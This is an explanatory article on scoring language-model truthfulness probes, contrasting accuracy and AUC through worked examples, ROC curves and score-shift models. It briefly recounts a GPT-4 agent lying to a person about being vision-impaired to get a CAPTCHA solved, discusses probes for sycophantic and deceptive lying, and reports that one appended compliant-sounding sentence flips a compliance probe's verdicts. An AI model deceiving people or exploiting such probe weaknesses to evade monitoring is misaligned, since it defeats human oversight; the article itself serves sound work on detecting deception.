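# Accuracy and AUC as measures of truthfulness probes: what each shows and where they disagree

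## What does a truthfulness probe output, and what do accuracy and AUC measure?

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that gives a numerical score to a statement a language model has just read or written. Its input is the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one) as it predicts the next token. A higher score means the statement is more likely false or, in some studies, more likely a lie.

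Researchers probe a model's internal activations because its text does not always reveal whether it had the correct information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites OpenAI's account of a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be vision-impaired. The agent had written in its scratchpad that it should make up an excuse, so the text revealed the lie. A probe is an attempt to detect such lies when there is no such note.

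Studies usually summarize a probe's performance with either accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which a statement counts as false. AUC (short for "area under the curve", also written AUROC) measures how well the scores rank false statements above true ones, and it needs no threshold. A probe can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and the two measures can rank a pair of probes in opposite orders.

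### From statements to scores

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each one through the language model, and saves the activations at one layer and (usually) one token. Each statement is now a vector $x$ of a few thousand numbers with a label attached. The researcher then fits a classifier to these vectors. Most probes are linear, which means that the score is a weighted sum:

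$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is a direction in the space of activations and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, the most common method, chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $s$, when mapped to a value between 0 and 1, fits the labels as well as possible. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation of the false statements minus the average of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark found that on larger models this difference in means classifies statements about as accurately as logistic regression does.

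To choose which layer and token to probe, Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a true and a false version of the same sentence, one position at a time, to see where the swap changed whether the model labelled the statement TRUE or FALSE. One group of influential positions was over the statement's last word and closing punctuation, so for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model they trained their probes on the full stop at layer 15. The method has changed little since. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates only linear probes, several of them logistic regressions on the last token of a statement or answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares three kinds of linear probe and three ways of training them: on the last token, on the average over all tokens, or on every token separately.

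Many training sets also contain each statement's negation. Without negations, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" may learn how strongly the two place names are associated, which tracks truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones.

### SAPLMA, an early probe

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a probe that later studies often revisit. It is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1.

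Their dataset holds 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they made true statements from rows in tables of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, ChatGPT generated well-known facts and their opposites. Two human annotators checked these, and they removed the 48 statements that either annotator questioned.

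Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for every topic. They left a topic out to stop the network from learning what true sentences about that topic, such as companies, tend to look like. They used activations from five layers of two language models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b. Half the test sentences were true, so guessing would give 50%. The same network trained on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, as did OPT-6.7b itself when prompted with a few labelled examples to classify the sentences as true or false.

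Accuracy varied widely by topic. With LLAMA2-7b, the probe got 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. The averages of 71% and 83% each come from the best of five layers, chosen using the same held-out topics that the averages are calculated from, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy slightly. The worst layers averaged 64% and 71%.

SAPLMA outputs the probability that a statement is *true*, so the score used here is 1 minus that output. For "The Earth is flat", the output was 0.034, so the score is 0.966. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" has a score of 0.012. But "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell count as true, has a score of 0.953, close to that of "The Earth is flat". They suspect that the language model had not learned the word "basketeer".

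### Three targets under one name

SAPLMA is trained on statements labeled true or false. Other studies use the term "truthfulness" but label a different property, so their scores have a different meaning.

One alternative is whether the model's answer to a question is correct. Marks and Tegmark distinguish this from what they study. "What country is Paris in? France" contains a right answer, but they do not treat it as a statement with a truth value. The other alternative is whether the model is lying, that is, asserting something that contradicts its own internal representation of the facts. A misinformed model can say false things without lying, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for often confusing this lack of knowledge with active deception. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false, but Marks and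 Tegmark classify the case as compliance.

The distinction matters because probes for one target don't always work equally well for the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on each of five types of truth carried over to the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) and on lying in a setting where the user expects falsehoods. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests one reason why training data may not determine which target a probe learns. If the model answers honestly in every training example, the true answer is always the same as the answer the task prescribes, so the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

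Accuracy and AUC are calculated the same way whether a probe is meant to detect false statements, wrong answers or lies, so "false" below can refer to any of the three.

### From scores to decisions

Suppose a probe gives six statements the scores in this table. The scores are invented, but the statements and labels come from the datasets of Azaria and Mitchell and of Marks and Tegmark. A historian of computing might dispute the label on the COBOL statement.

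| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Denver is in Vietnam | false | 0.90 |
| Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language | true | 0.70 |
| The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34 | false | 0.45 |
| Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | true | 0.30 |
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | true | 0.20 |
| The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1 | true | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, any statement scoring above 0.5 counts as false. Each statement then falls into one of four categories. The Denver statement is a true positive because it is false and scores above the threshold. The Grace Hopper statement is a false positive because it is true but scores above the threshold. The statement with the wrong atomic number is a false negative because it is false but scores only 0.45. The remaining three are true negatives.

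The standard rates follow from these four counts:

- True positive rate, or recall: the share of false statements above the threshold. Here 1 of 2, or 0.5.
- False positive rate: the share of true statements above the threshold. Here 1 of 4, or 0.25.
- Accuracy: the share of all statements on the correct side. Here (1 + 3) / 6 = 0.667.
- Balanced accuracy: the mean of the share of false statements and the share of true statements on the correct side. Here (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625.

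An accuracy of 0.667 is no better than what you would get by calling all six statements true, since four of them are. That rule would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

All four rates belong to one threshold. Move it, and they move:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
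| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Depending on the threshold, the same six scores give accuracies from 0.333 to 0.833. Only someone with the test labels can know which threshold gives the best attainable accuracy, 0.833. Two thresholds reach it, with a different mistake at each. At 0.80 the probe misses the false statement about an atomic number, and at 0.40 it catches both false statements but also flags the true one about Grace Hopper.

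### The ROC curve and the area under it

Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, argued that comparing two classifiers at a single threshold is ambiguous because one pair of true and false positive rates doesn't show how much one rate would worsen as the other improved if the threshold moved. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection, shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. Bradley recommended the area under this curve (AUC) over accuracy as a single-number summary.

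For the six statements, the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing counts as false. The curve rises to 0.5 when the threshold drops past Denver, moves right to 0.25 past Grace Hopper, and rises to 1 past the wrong atomic number. It then runs flat to the right-hand edge because the last three statements are all true. The area under the curve consists of two rectangles, one 0.25 wide and 0.5 high and the other 0.75 wide and 1 high.

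$$\text{AUC} = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.875$$

The AUC can also be computed without a curve, by pairing each false statement with each true one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the false statement has the higher score. Here there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The Denver statement scores higher than all four true statements. The statement with the wrong atomic number scores higher than three of them but lower than the Grace Hopper statement. The false statement therefore scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, which again gives 0.875.

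The agreement is no accident. Every true statement moves the curve one step to the right, by 1/4 in this case. The height of the curve at that step is the share of false statements that the falling threshold has already passed, in other words the share that outscore this particular true statement. Adding up width times height over all the true statements therefore counts the correctly ordered pairs and divides by the number of pairs. With continuous scores the sum becomes an integral, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the short proof. Writing $f_T$ for the density of scores among true statements:

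$$\text{AUC} = \int \text{TPR}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt = \Pr(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}})$$

An AUC of 0.875 means that a randomly chosen false statement has an 87.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen true one. If the two scores tie, the pair usually counts as half. Scores unrelated to the labels give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. If the test set contains only true or only false statements, there are no pairs to compare and AUC is undefined, as *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) notes.

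### What shifting and stretching the scores does

Pair counting uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores does not change AUC. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this as one of AUC's attractions.

Accuracy, unlike AUC, can change when every score shifts by the same amount. With the threshold kept at 0.5, adding 0.10 to all six scores raises the score of the statement with the wrong atomic number from 0.45 to 0.55. That statement is now correctly classified as false, so accuracy rises from 0.667 to 0.833. Adding 0.45 instead raises even the lowest score to 0.55, so every statement is classified as false and accuracy falls to 0.333. AUC is 0.875 in all of these cases because the same seven pairs are still in the right order.

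Stretching works similarly. Multiply every score by 1.2 and accuracy is 0.833; multiply by 6 and it is 0.333. (A stretch centred on the threshold itself is harmless, since no score changes sides.)

In a linear probe, the constant $b$ in $w \cdot x + b$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUC. AUC depends only on the direction $w$, while accuracy also depends on $b$ and the threshold. A probe with an excellent direction but a badly placed constant will have a high AUC and poor accuracy.

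Reversing the order is another matter. Multiply all the scores by −1 and every correctly ordered pair becomes a wrong one, so an AUC of 0.875 turns into 0.125. Swapping the labels has the same effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* applies this to probes fitted on honest answers and then tested on deceptive ones. One set of scores can serve as a test of "true answer" or of "prescribed answer", and since those labels are opposites in the deceptive data, the two AUCs must add up to exactly 1, whatever the language model does. (Swap the scores and the labels together and nothing changes, which is why SAPLMA's habit of scoring truth instead of falsehood makes no difference to its AUC.)

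### AUC from yes-or-no outputs

AUC is calculated from the probe's scores. A user can easily give a program the decisions by mistake, with a 1 for each statement above the threshold and a 0 for each one below, and the program will still return a plausible number between 0 and 1.

A threshold of 0.5 turns the six scores above into 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Denver now scores higher than three of the statements it is paired with and ties with Grace Hopper. The wrong atomic number scores lower than Grace Hopper and ties with the other three. With one point for each of the three wins and half a point for each of the four ties, the eight pairs total 5 points, which gives 5/8, or 0.625. This equals the balanced accuracy calculated earlier, while the AUC from the original scores was 0.875.

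Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that this always happens. Write $p$ for the true positive rate and $q$ for the share of true statements correctly below the threshold. A false statement wins its pair with probability $pq$ and ties with probability $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. Counting ties as half:

$$pq + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The right-hand side is balanced accuracy. Muschelli also ran a table of 169 cases, with $p$ = 50/85 and $q$ = 52/84, through common statistical software. Python's scikit-learn, several R packages and SAS all gave an AUC of 0.604, the mean of $p$ and $q$. Stata gave 0.604 with one command and 0.364 with another, because the second command counts ties as zero and therefore returns $pq$.

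The practice is common enough that Muschelli could cite eleven published analyses from 2011 to 2018 that applied ROC curves or AUC to binary or categorical predictors. It makes a probe's AUC depend on a threshold, though readers expect AUC not to. The result can still be correct by luck, as it would have been in the example with a threshold of 0.40, where the yes-or-no decisions would have given an AUC of 0.875. A reader can suspect the error when a paper's AUC exactly matches its balanced accuracy (or its plain accuracy, if the test set is half true and half false), or when the ROC curve is two straight lines meeting at a single corner. That corner represents the only threshold in the data, so when only decisions are available, a paper would do better to report the true-positive and false-positive rates.

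## How can accuracy and AUC rank the same probes in opposite orders?

Two probes, A and B, score the same ten statements, five false (F) and five true (T). Each probe classifies its five highest-scoring statements as false. Each probe's string shows the statements' actual labels from highest score to lowest, with a gap at the threshold.

| Probe | Labels from highest score to lowest | Accuracy | AUC |
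|---|---|---|---|
| A | TFFFF TTTTF | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| B | FFFTT FFTTT | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Probe A makes two mistakes, one on each side of the gap, so its accuracy is 8/10. Four of its false statements each outscore four true ones, and the fifth outscores none, so it orders 16 of the 25 pairs correctly. Probe B makes four mistakes but orders 21 pairs correctly. Probe A is therefore 0.20 higher than B in accuracy but 0.20 lower in AUC.

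The difference lies in how far each mistake is from the threshold. A's mistakes are as bad as they could be: a true statement has the highest score of all, and a false one has the lowest. Together they spoil nine pairs. B's four mistakes all sit right next to the threshold and spoil only four pairs. Accuracy counts a mistake as one statement wherever it falls. (Real probes do make mistakes like A's, as SAPLMA did with "Kevin Durant is basketeer".)

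*How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* proves that swapping a neighboring F and T changes the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one. With 25 pairs, each swap changes AUC by 0.04. If both statements are on the same side of the threshold, accuracy stays the same. If they are on opposite sides, both change sides and accuracy changes by 0.20. For example, a swap across B's threshold, giving FFFTF TFTTT, would raise its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 but its AUC only from 0.84 to 0.88.

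### When the threshold causes the reversal

B's threshold can be changed so that it labels more or fewer than five statements false. If it labels the top seven false, it catches all five false statements and wrongly flags two true ones, for an accuracy of 0.80. If it labels only the top three false, it misses two false statements and flags no true ones, which also gives 0.80. A's best attainable accuracy is 0.80 too, and its original threshold already achieved that. The two probes therefore tie when each uses its best threshold, so A's lead in accuracy came only from where the thresholds were set.

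Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, produced this kind of reversal in a larger simulation, with 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each. One classifier ordered the cases as well as any classifier could, but its predicted probabilities were wrong. Another was calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies, but it ordered the cases less well. The calibrated classifier had higher accuracy. But when Vashistha and Farahi varied the threshold, the classifier that ordered the cases best reached about the same maximum accuracy as the ideal classifier, and the calibrated one stayed below it.

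A milder reversal occurred among real systems that are not probes. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) used nine data sets to compare eleven systems that score whether a generated text is faithful to its source. A language model called ANLI had the best average AUC, 81.5%, and a question-answering system called Q2 came third with 80.7%. To measure accuracy on each data set, Opitz set each system's threshold using the other eight. Q2 then came first with 75.0%, and ANLI second with 74.0%.

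The threshold seems to explain at least part of this. When Opitz chose a single cut-off for each system using data from the same domain as the test, ANLI led again, 77.7% to 77.6%. The margins are too thin for me to say which system is better, and the more useful lesson is how easily the order changed.

### When a reversal survives the best thresholds

Probe C orders the statements FFTFT FTFTT, which gives an AUC of 19/25, or 0.76. This table gives the accuracy of all three probes at every possible threshold, from calling no statements false to calling all ten false.

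| Number called false | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probe B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

C's accuracy never exceeds 0.70 at any threshold. A therefore has a higher best accuracy than C (0.80 to 0.70) but a lower AUC (0.64 to 0.76). The two measures disagree even when each probe uses its most accurate threshold.

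A probe's best attainable accuracy is the largest number in its row. AUC is related to the row's average instead, since on a given test set the average accuracy over all thresholds increases linearly with AUC. The averages are 0.56 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.62 for C, the same order as their AUCs. A has one very good threshold but poor ones at both ends, so its average is lower than that of C, which is mediocre at nearly every threshold.

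### Crossing ROC curves

The ROC curves of A and C show the same disagreement. A's top-scoring statement is true, so its curve first runs right along the bottom to a false positive rate of 0.2. It then climbs straight up to a true positive rate of 0.8, runs flat to the right-hand edge, and rises to 1 there.

C's ROC curve rises in steps. The true positive rate is 0.4 at a false positive rate of 0, then increases by 0.2 at each of the false positive rates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It stays at 1.0 from there.

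C's curve is higher than A's until the false positive rate reaches 0.2. A's is higher from 0.2 to 0.4, the two coincide from 0.4 to 0.6, and C's is higher again after that. The area between the curves is 0.08 in each of the two ranges where C's is higher and 0.04 in the range where A's is higher, so C's AUC is 0.12 greater than A's.

Accuracy depends on only one point on each curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that points of equal expected cost lie on a straight line. If both kinds of error count equally, these are lines of equal accuracy, and their slope is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, which is 1 here. Sliding such a line toward the top left corner until it just touches the curve gives the best attainable accuracy. For A, the line touches the corner where the false positive rate is 0.2 and the true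 positive rate is 0.8. Lowering the rest of A's curve would reduce its AUC without changing its best accuracy.

The better probe can then depend on how many false alarms a user will accept. If the false positive rate must stay below 0.2, C detects 40% of the false statements and A detects none. At a limit of exactly 0.2, A detects 80% and C detects 60%. At a limit of 0.6, C detects all of them and A still detects 80%.

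Curves can cross in the same way without the coarse steps of a ten-statement test. Suppose that for two probes the scores of true statements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one probe, the scores of false statements have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. For the other, they have mean 3 and standard deviation 3. With normal scores, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* gives

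$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_F - \mu_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_T^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for false (F) and true (T) statements, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUCs come to 0.856 for the narrow probe and 0.829 for the wide one. If half the statements are false, their best attainable accuracies are 0.773 and 0.813, in the opposite order.

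The wide probe scores many false statements far above almost all true ones. At its best threshold, it flags 68% of false statements and only 6% of true ones. But it also scores about 16% of false statements below the average true statement, compared with 7% for the narrow probe. These false statements score below most true ones, which lowers AUC. How far they fall below the threshold doesn't affect accuracy.

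### What one operating point reveals about AUC

Papers sometimes report only a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ at one threshold. These do not determine the AUC, but they do limit it. Sort the pairs of one false and one true statement by where the two statements fall:

- In a share $t(1-f)$ of pairs, the false statement is above the threshold and the true one below. These pairs are certainly in the right order.
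- In a share $f(1-t)$, it is the other way around, and the order is certainly wrong.
- In the remaining pairs, both statements are on the same side, and their order could be either.

If all the undecided pairs are wrong, the AUC is $t(1-f)$. If they are all right, it is everything except the pairs that are certainly wrong. Hence

$$t(1-f) \le \text{AUC} \le 1 - f(1-t)$$

For $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, AUC can range from 0.64 to 0.96. Probe A has these rates, and its AUC is 0.64, the lowest possible. Reordering the statements within each half to FFFFT FTTTT would raise its AUC to 0.96 without changing any of its decisions. Probe B has $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, which allow an AUC from 0.36 to 0.84, and its AUC is 0.84, the highest possible.

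If a probe is equally accurate on false and true statements, so that $t = 1 - f$, the limits are:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible AUC | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

A probe with an accuracy of 0.60 could in principle have a higher AUC than one with an accuracy of 0.90, but not a higher AUC than one with 0.95, because the ranges of possible AUCs at 0.60 and 0.95 don't overlap.

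The midpoint of the range is always $(t + 1 - f)/2$. This is the balanced accuracy, and it is also the AUC computed from the yes-or-no decisions alone.

These limits allow for very odd curves, and they narrow if we assume something about the curve's shape. van den Hout (2003), in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, derived limits for any rising curve and tighter ones for a concave curve, whose slope never increases from left to right. If the curve is concave, a statement with a higher score is always at least as likely to be false. A's curve breaks this rule at both ends. A concave curve cannot dip below the straight lines from its known point to the bottom left and top right corners, so its AUC is at least the balanced accuracy. It also cannot rise above a straight line that touches it at that point. For $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, these two conditions narrow the range to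 between 0.80 and 0.92. Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, also obtains tighter limits for "well-behaved" curves.

For $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, the AUC of a concave curve must lie between 0.60 and 0.68, so two probes with concave curves and the operating points of A and B could not rank in the opposite order on AUC. A badly placed threshold on a concave curve tends to produce mostly one kind of error. For example, a probe that flags every false statement and 80% of the true ones has an accuracy of 0.60 on a balanced test set, but its AUC could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. When a paper reports low accuracy and a high AUC, lopsided error rates are a good reason to suspect the threshold.

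### The average AUC at a given error rate

The limits show what is possible, not what is typical. Cortes and Mohri (2003), in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, calculated the mean and variance of AUC over all rankings with the same number of errors, treating each ranking as equally likely. With $m$ false statements, $n$ true ones and $k$ errors, the mean is

$$1 - \frac{k}{m+n} - \frac{(n-m)^2(m+n+1)}{4mn}\left(\frac{k}{m+n} - \frac{\sum_{x=0}^{k-1}\binom{m+n}{x}}{\sum_{x=0}^{k}\binom{m+n+1}{x}}\right)$$

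The first two terms together equal the accuracy. If the classes are the same size, $n - m$ is zero, so the long term is zero and the mean AUC equals the accuracy. If the classes differ in size, the mean AUC is lower than the accuracy.

If a probe makes two errors on five false and five true statements, there are 67 possible rankings (the number called false can vary). Their AUCs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.095, and only five are as low as A's or lower. With four errors, the mean falls to 0.60 and the standard deviation rises to 0.137. If we draw a two-error ranking and a four-error ranking at random, the four-error ranking has the higher AUC about 9% of the time, and reversals as large as the one between A and B are rarer.

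Accuracy and AUC are much less closely connected when the classes are unequal. With two false and eight true statements, two errors still mean an accuracy of 0.80, but the mean AUC is only 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In 45 of the 67 rankings, the probe calls every statement true, which gives an accuracy of 0.80 whatever the order of the scores.

Because mean AUC rises steadily with accuracy, Cortes and Mohri conclude that, on average, a method that minimizes errors also does well on AUC. Individual exceptions are possible because AUC varies around that mean. Their assumption that all rankings are equally likely is also questionable. They grant that mistakes may be less common at very high or very low ranks, but say they cannot justify assuming such a bias in general. If a probe's mistakes do cluster near its threshold, its AUC will tend to be higher than these averages suggest.

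In several of their experiments, accuracy and AUC rank two algorithms in opposite orders. They compared RankBoost, which directly maximizes the number of correctly ordered pairs, with published results for AUCsplit, which optimizes AUC only locally. The data sets are standard classification problems unrelated to language models, and the figures are percentages.

| Data set | AUCsplit accuracy | RankBoost accuracy | AUCsplit AUC | RankBoost AUC |
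|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Wpbc | 69.5 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 80.4 |
| Ionosphere | 89.6 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 98.0 |
| Pima | 72.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 84.8 |
| Page-blocks | 96.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Yeast | 71.1 | 45.3 | 73.3 | 78.5 |

RankBoost has the lower accuracy and the higher AUC in all five rows. Some of the differences are small relative to their margins of error, and the AUCsplit figures come from a different paper. The yeast result comes mostly from the choice of threshold. The larger class makes up 68.8% of the data set, so a threshold that put every case in that class would raise RankBoost's accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8%.

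### When no reversal is possible

Accuracy and AUC cannot rank two probes in opposite orders if one probe's ROC curve lies on or above the other's everywhere and each probe uses its most accurate threshold. The higher curve has at least as much area under it. The higher probe also has a threshold with the same false positive rate as the lower probe's best threshold and at least as high a true positive rate. At that threshold, it makes no more mistakes than the lower probe on either true or false statements, so it is at least as accurate whatever the base rate. Provost and Fawcett prove a more general result of this kind for any metric that never gets worse when the true positive rate rises or the false positive rate falls.

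For example, probe B's ROC curve rises vertically to a true positive rate of 0.6, stays flat until the false positive rate reaches 0.4, then rises vertically to 1 and stays there. It is never below probe C's curve, and B has both the higher AUC (0.84 to 0.76) and the higher best attainable accuracy (0.80 to 0.70).

Which probe has the higher accuracy depends on where the thresholds are set. If C calls its top four statements false and B calls its top five false, C has the higher accuracy, 0.70 to 0.60. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* points out that even two classifiers with identical ROC curves can differ in accuracy.

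Crossing curves don't guarantee a reversal. The curves of A and B cross, since A's is higher between false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4, but A's best attainable accuracy doesn't exceed B's at any base rate. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of all the curves, which is the line a string would make if pulled tight over their outermost points, and show that the highest accuracy is always available at one of the hull's corners. B's two corners, at (0, 0.6) and (0.4, 1), are both on the hull. A's best point, (0.2, 0.8), is halfway along the straight line between them, so A ties with B when half the statements are false, and B is ahead at every other base rate.

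## Why can accuracy fall while AUC holds or rises?

The two measures can also diverge for a single probe when a researcher applies it to new data. Accuracy can drop close to chance while AUC stays as high as before or rises. This usually happens because all the scores have shifted up or down together while the threshold has stayed the same.

### Two normal curves and one threshold

Suppose that half the statements are false, and that the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for false statements. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. The ranking depends only on $d'$.

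With both standard deviations equal to 1, the earlier formula for the AUC of normal scores becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The most accurate threshold is midway between the two means, where the curves cross. A false statement scores above that point with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, and a true one scores below it with the same probability. Hence

$$\text{best attainable accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

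Now put the threshold $b$ standard deviations above the midpoint. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the constant in a linear probe's formula.) The probe catches fewer false statements, a share of $\Phi(d'/2 - b)$, and correctly passes more true ones, a share of $\Phi(d'/2 + b)$. Accuracy is the mean of the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - b\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} + b\right)\right]$$

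A threshold the same distance below the midpoint swaps the two shares and gives the same accuracy. Balanced accuracy is defined as the mean of the two shares, so both accuracy formulas hold for it at any base rate.

| $d'$ | AUC | Best accuracy | Accuracy, 0.5 off centre | Accuracy, 1 off centre | Accuracy, 2 off centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
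| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

A probe with $d' = 2$ and a threshold midway between the mean scores of true and false statements has an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.84 on its original data. On a new topic, the mean score is 1.75 higher for true statements and 2.25 higher for false ones. The separation grows to 2.5, so AUC rises to 0.96. But the midpoint has moved up by 2 and the threshold has stayed the same, so the probe now flags 99.9% of the false statements and 77% of the true ones, and its accuracy falls to 0.61. Raising the threshold by 2 would bring accuracy to 0.89.

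Small shifts in the scores lower accuracy only slightly. Near the midpoint, a shift adds errors of one kind but removes almost as many of the other, so the loss grows with the square of the shift. For $d' = 2$, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points with a shift of half a standard deviation, 10 with a shift of one and 26 with a shift of two. Accuracy in this model stays above 0.5 however far the scores move, because the most extreme shift puts every statement in one class, which is correct for half of a balanced test. If accuracy on a balanced test is well below 0.5, something else is wrong, such as a reversed ranking.

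How closely do real probes follow these curves? Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the AUC formula for a probe with direction $w$, where the separation is

$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and $\Sigma$ is the average of their covariance matrices. The derivation requires the scores to be normal within each class, but not the activations. That is a much weaker condition, since a weighted sum of thousands of numbers tends to look normal even when the individual numbers don't. Ying and colleagues then applied logistic-regression probes trained on one data set to another, estimated $d'$ on half of the new data, and measured AUC on the other half. The results largely fell on the predicted curve, which had no fitted parameters.

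Because $\Sigma$ averages the two classes, the AUC formula still holds if scores are more spread out for false statements than for true ones. The accuracy formulas require equal spreads, so the accuracies they give for published probes below are estimates, typically within a few points of the actual values.

### Why the scores move together

If the average activation on the new data differs from the old average by a vector $v$, a linear probe's average score changes by $w \cdot v$. Dividing this change by the standard deviation of the scores expresses it in the units used above.

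Nothing in the training makes $w \cdot v$ zero, so it would be exactly zero only by luck. A probe trained only on statements about cities learns a direction that separates true from false statements about cities. Activations for chemistry statements differ from those for city statements in many ways unrelated to truth, but activations barely vary in those ways within the training set, so the training data provide little evidence about how to weight them.

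Wording can have the same effect, especially near the token that the probe reads. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built probes that use the activation at the last token to score whether a described case breaks a written rule. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of the text reversed the probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the start changed almost nothing. If every text in a new data set ended with such a compliant-sounding sentence, all the scores would move in the same direction.

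Prompt format matters for a similar reason. A probe trained on activations at the full stop ending a statement may later be applied to activations at the token where a model answers "yes" or "no", or at a token inside a chat template. Activations differ systematically between these kinds of token, whether or not the content is true.

The effect of answer length depends on how a study combines token scores into one. Suppose the final score is the highest token score, and token scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is about 1.5 for ten tokens and 2.5 for a hundred, so the extra length alone raises the score by about one standard deviation. Real token scores are correlated, which makes the increase smaller. Averaging avoids this shift unless early and late tokens tend to score differently. However, averages over longer answers vary less, which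 also changes the share of them above a fixed threshold.

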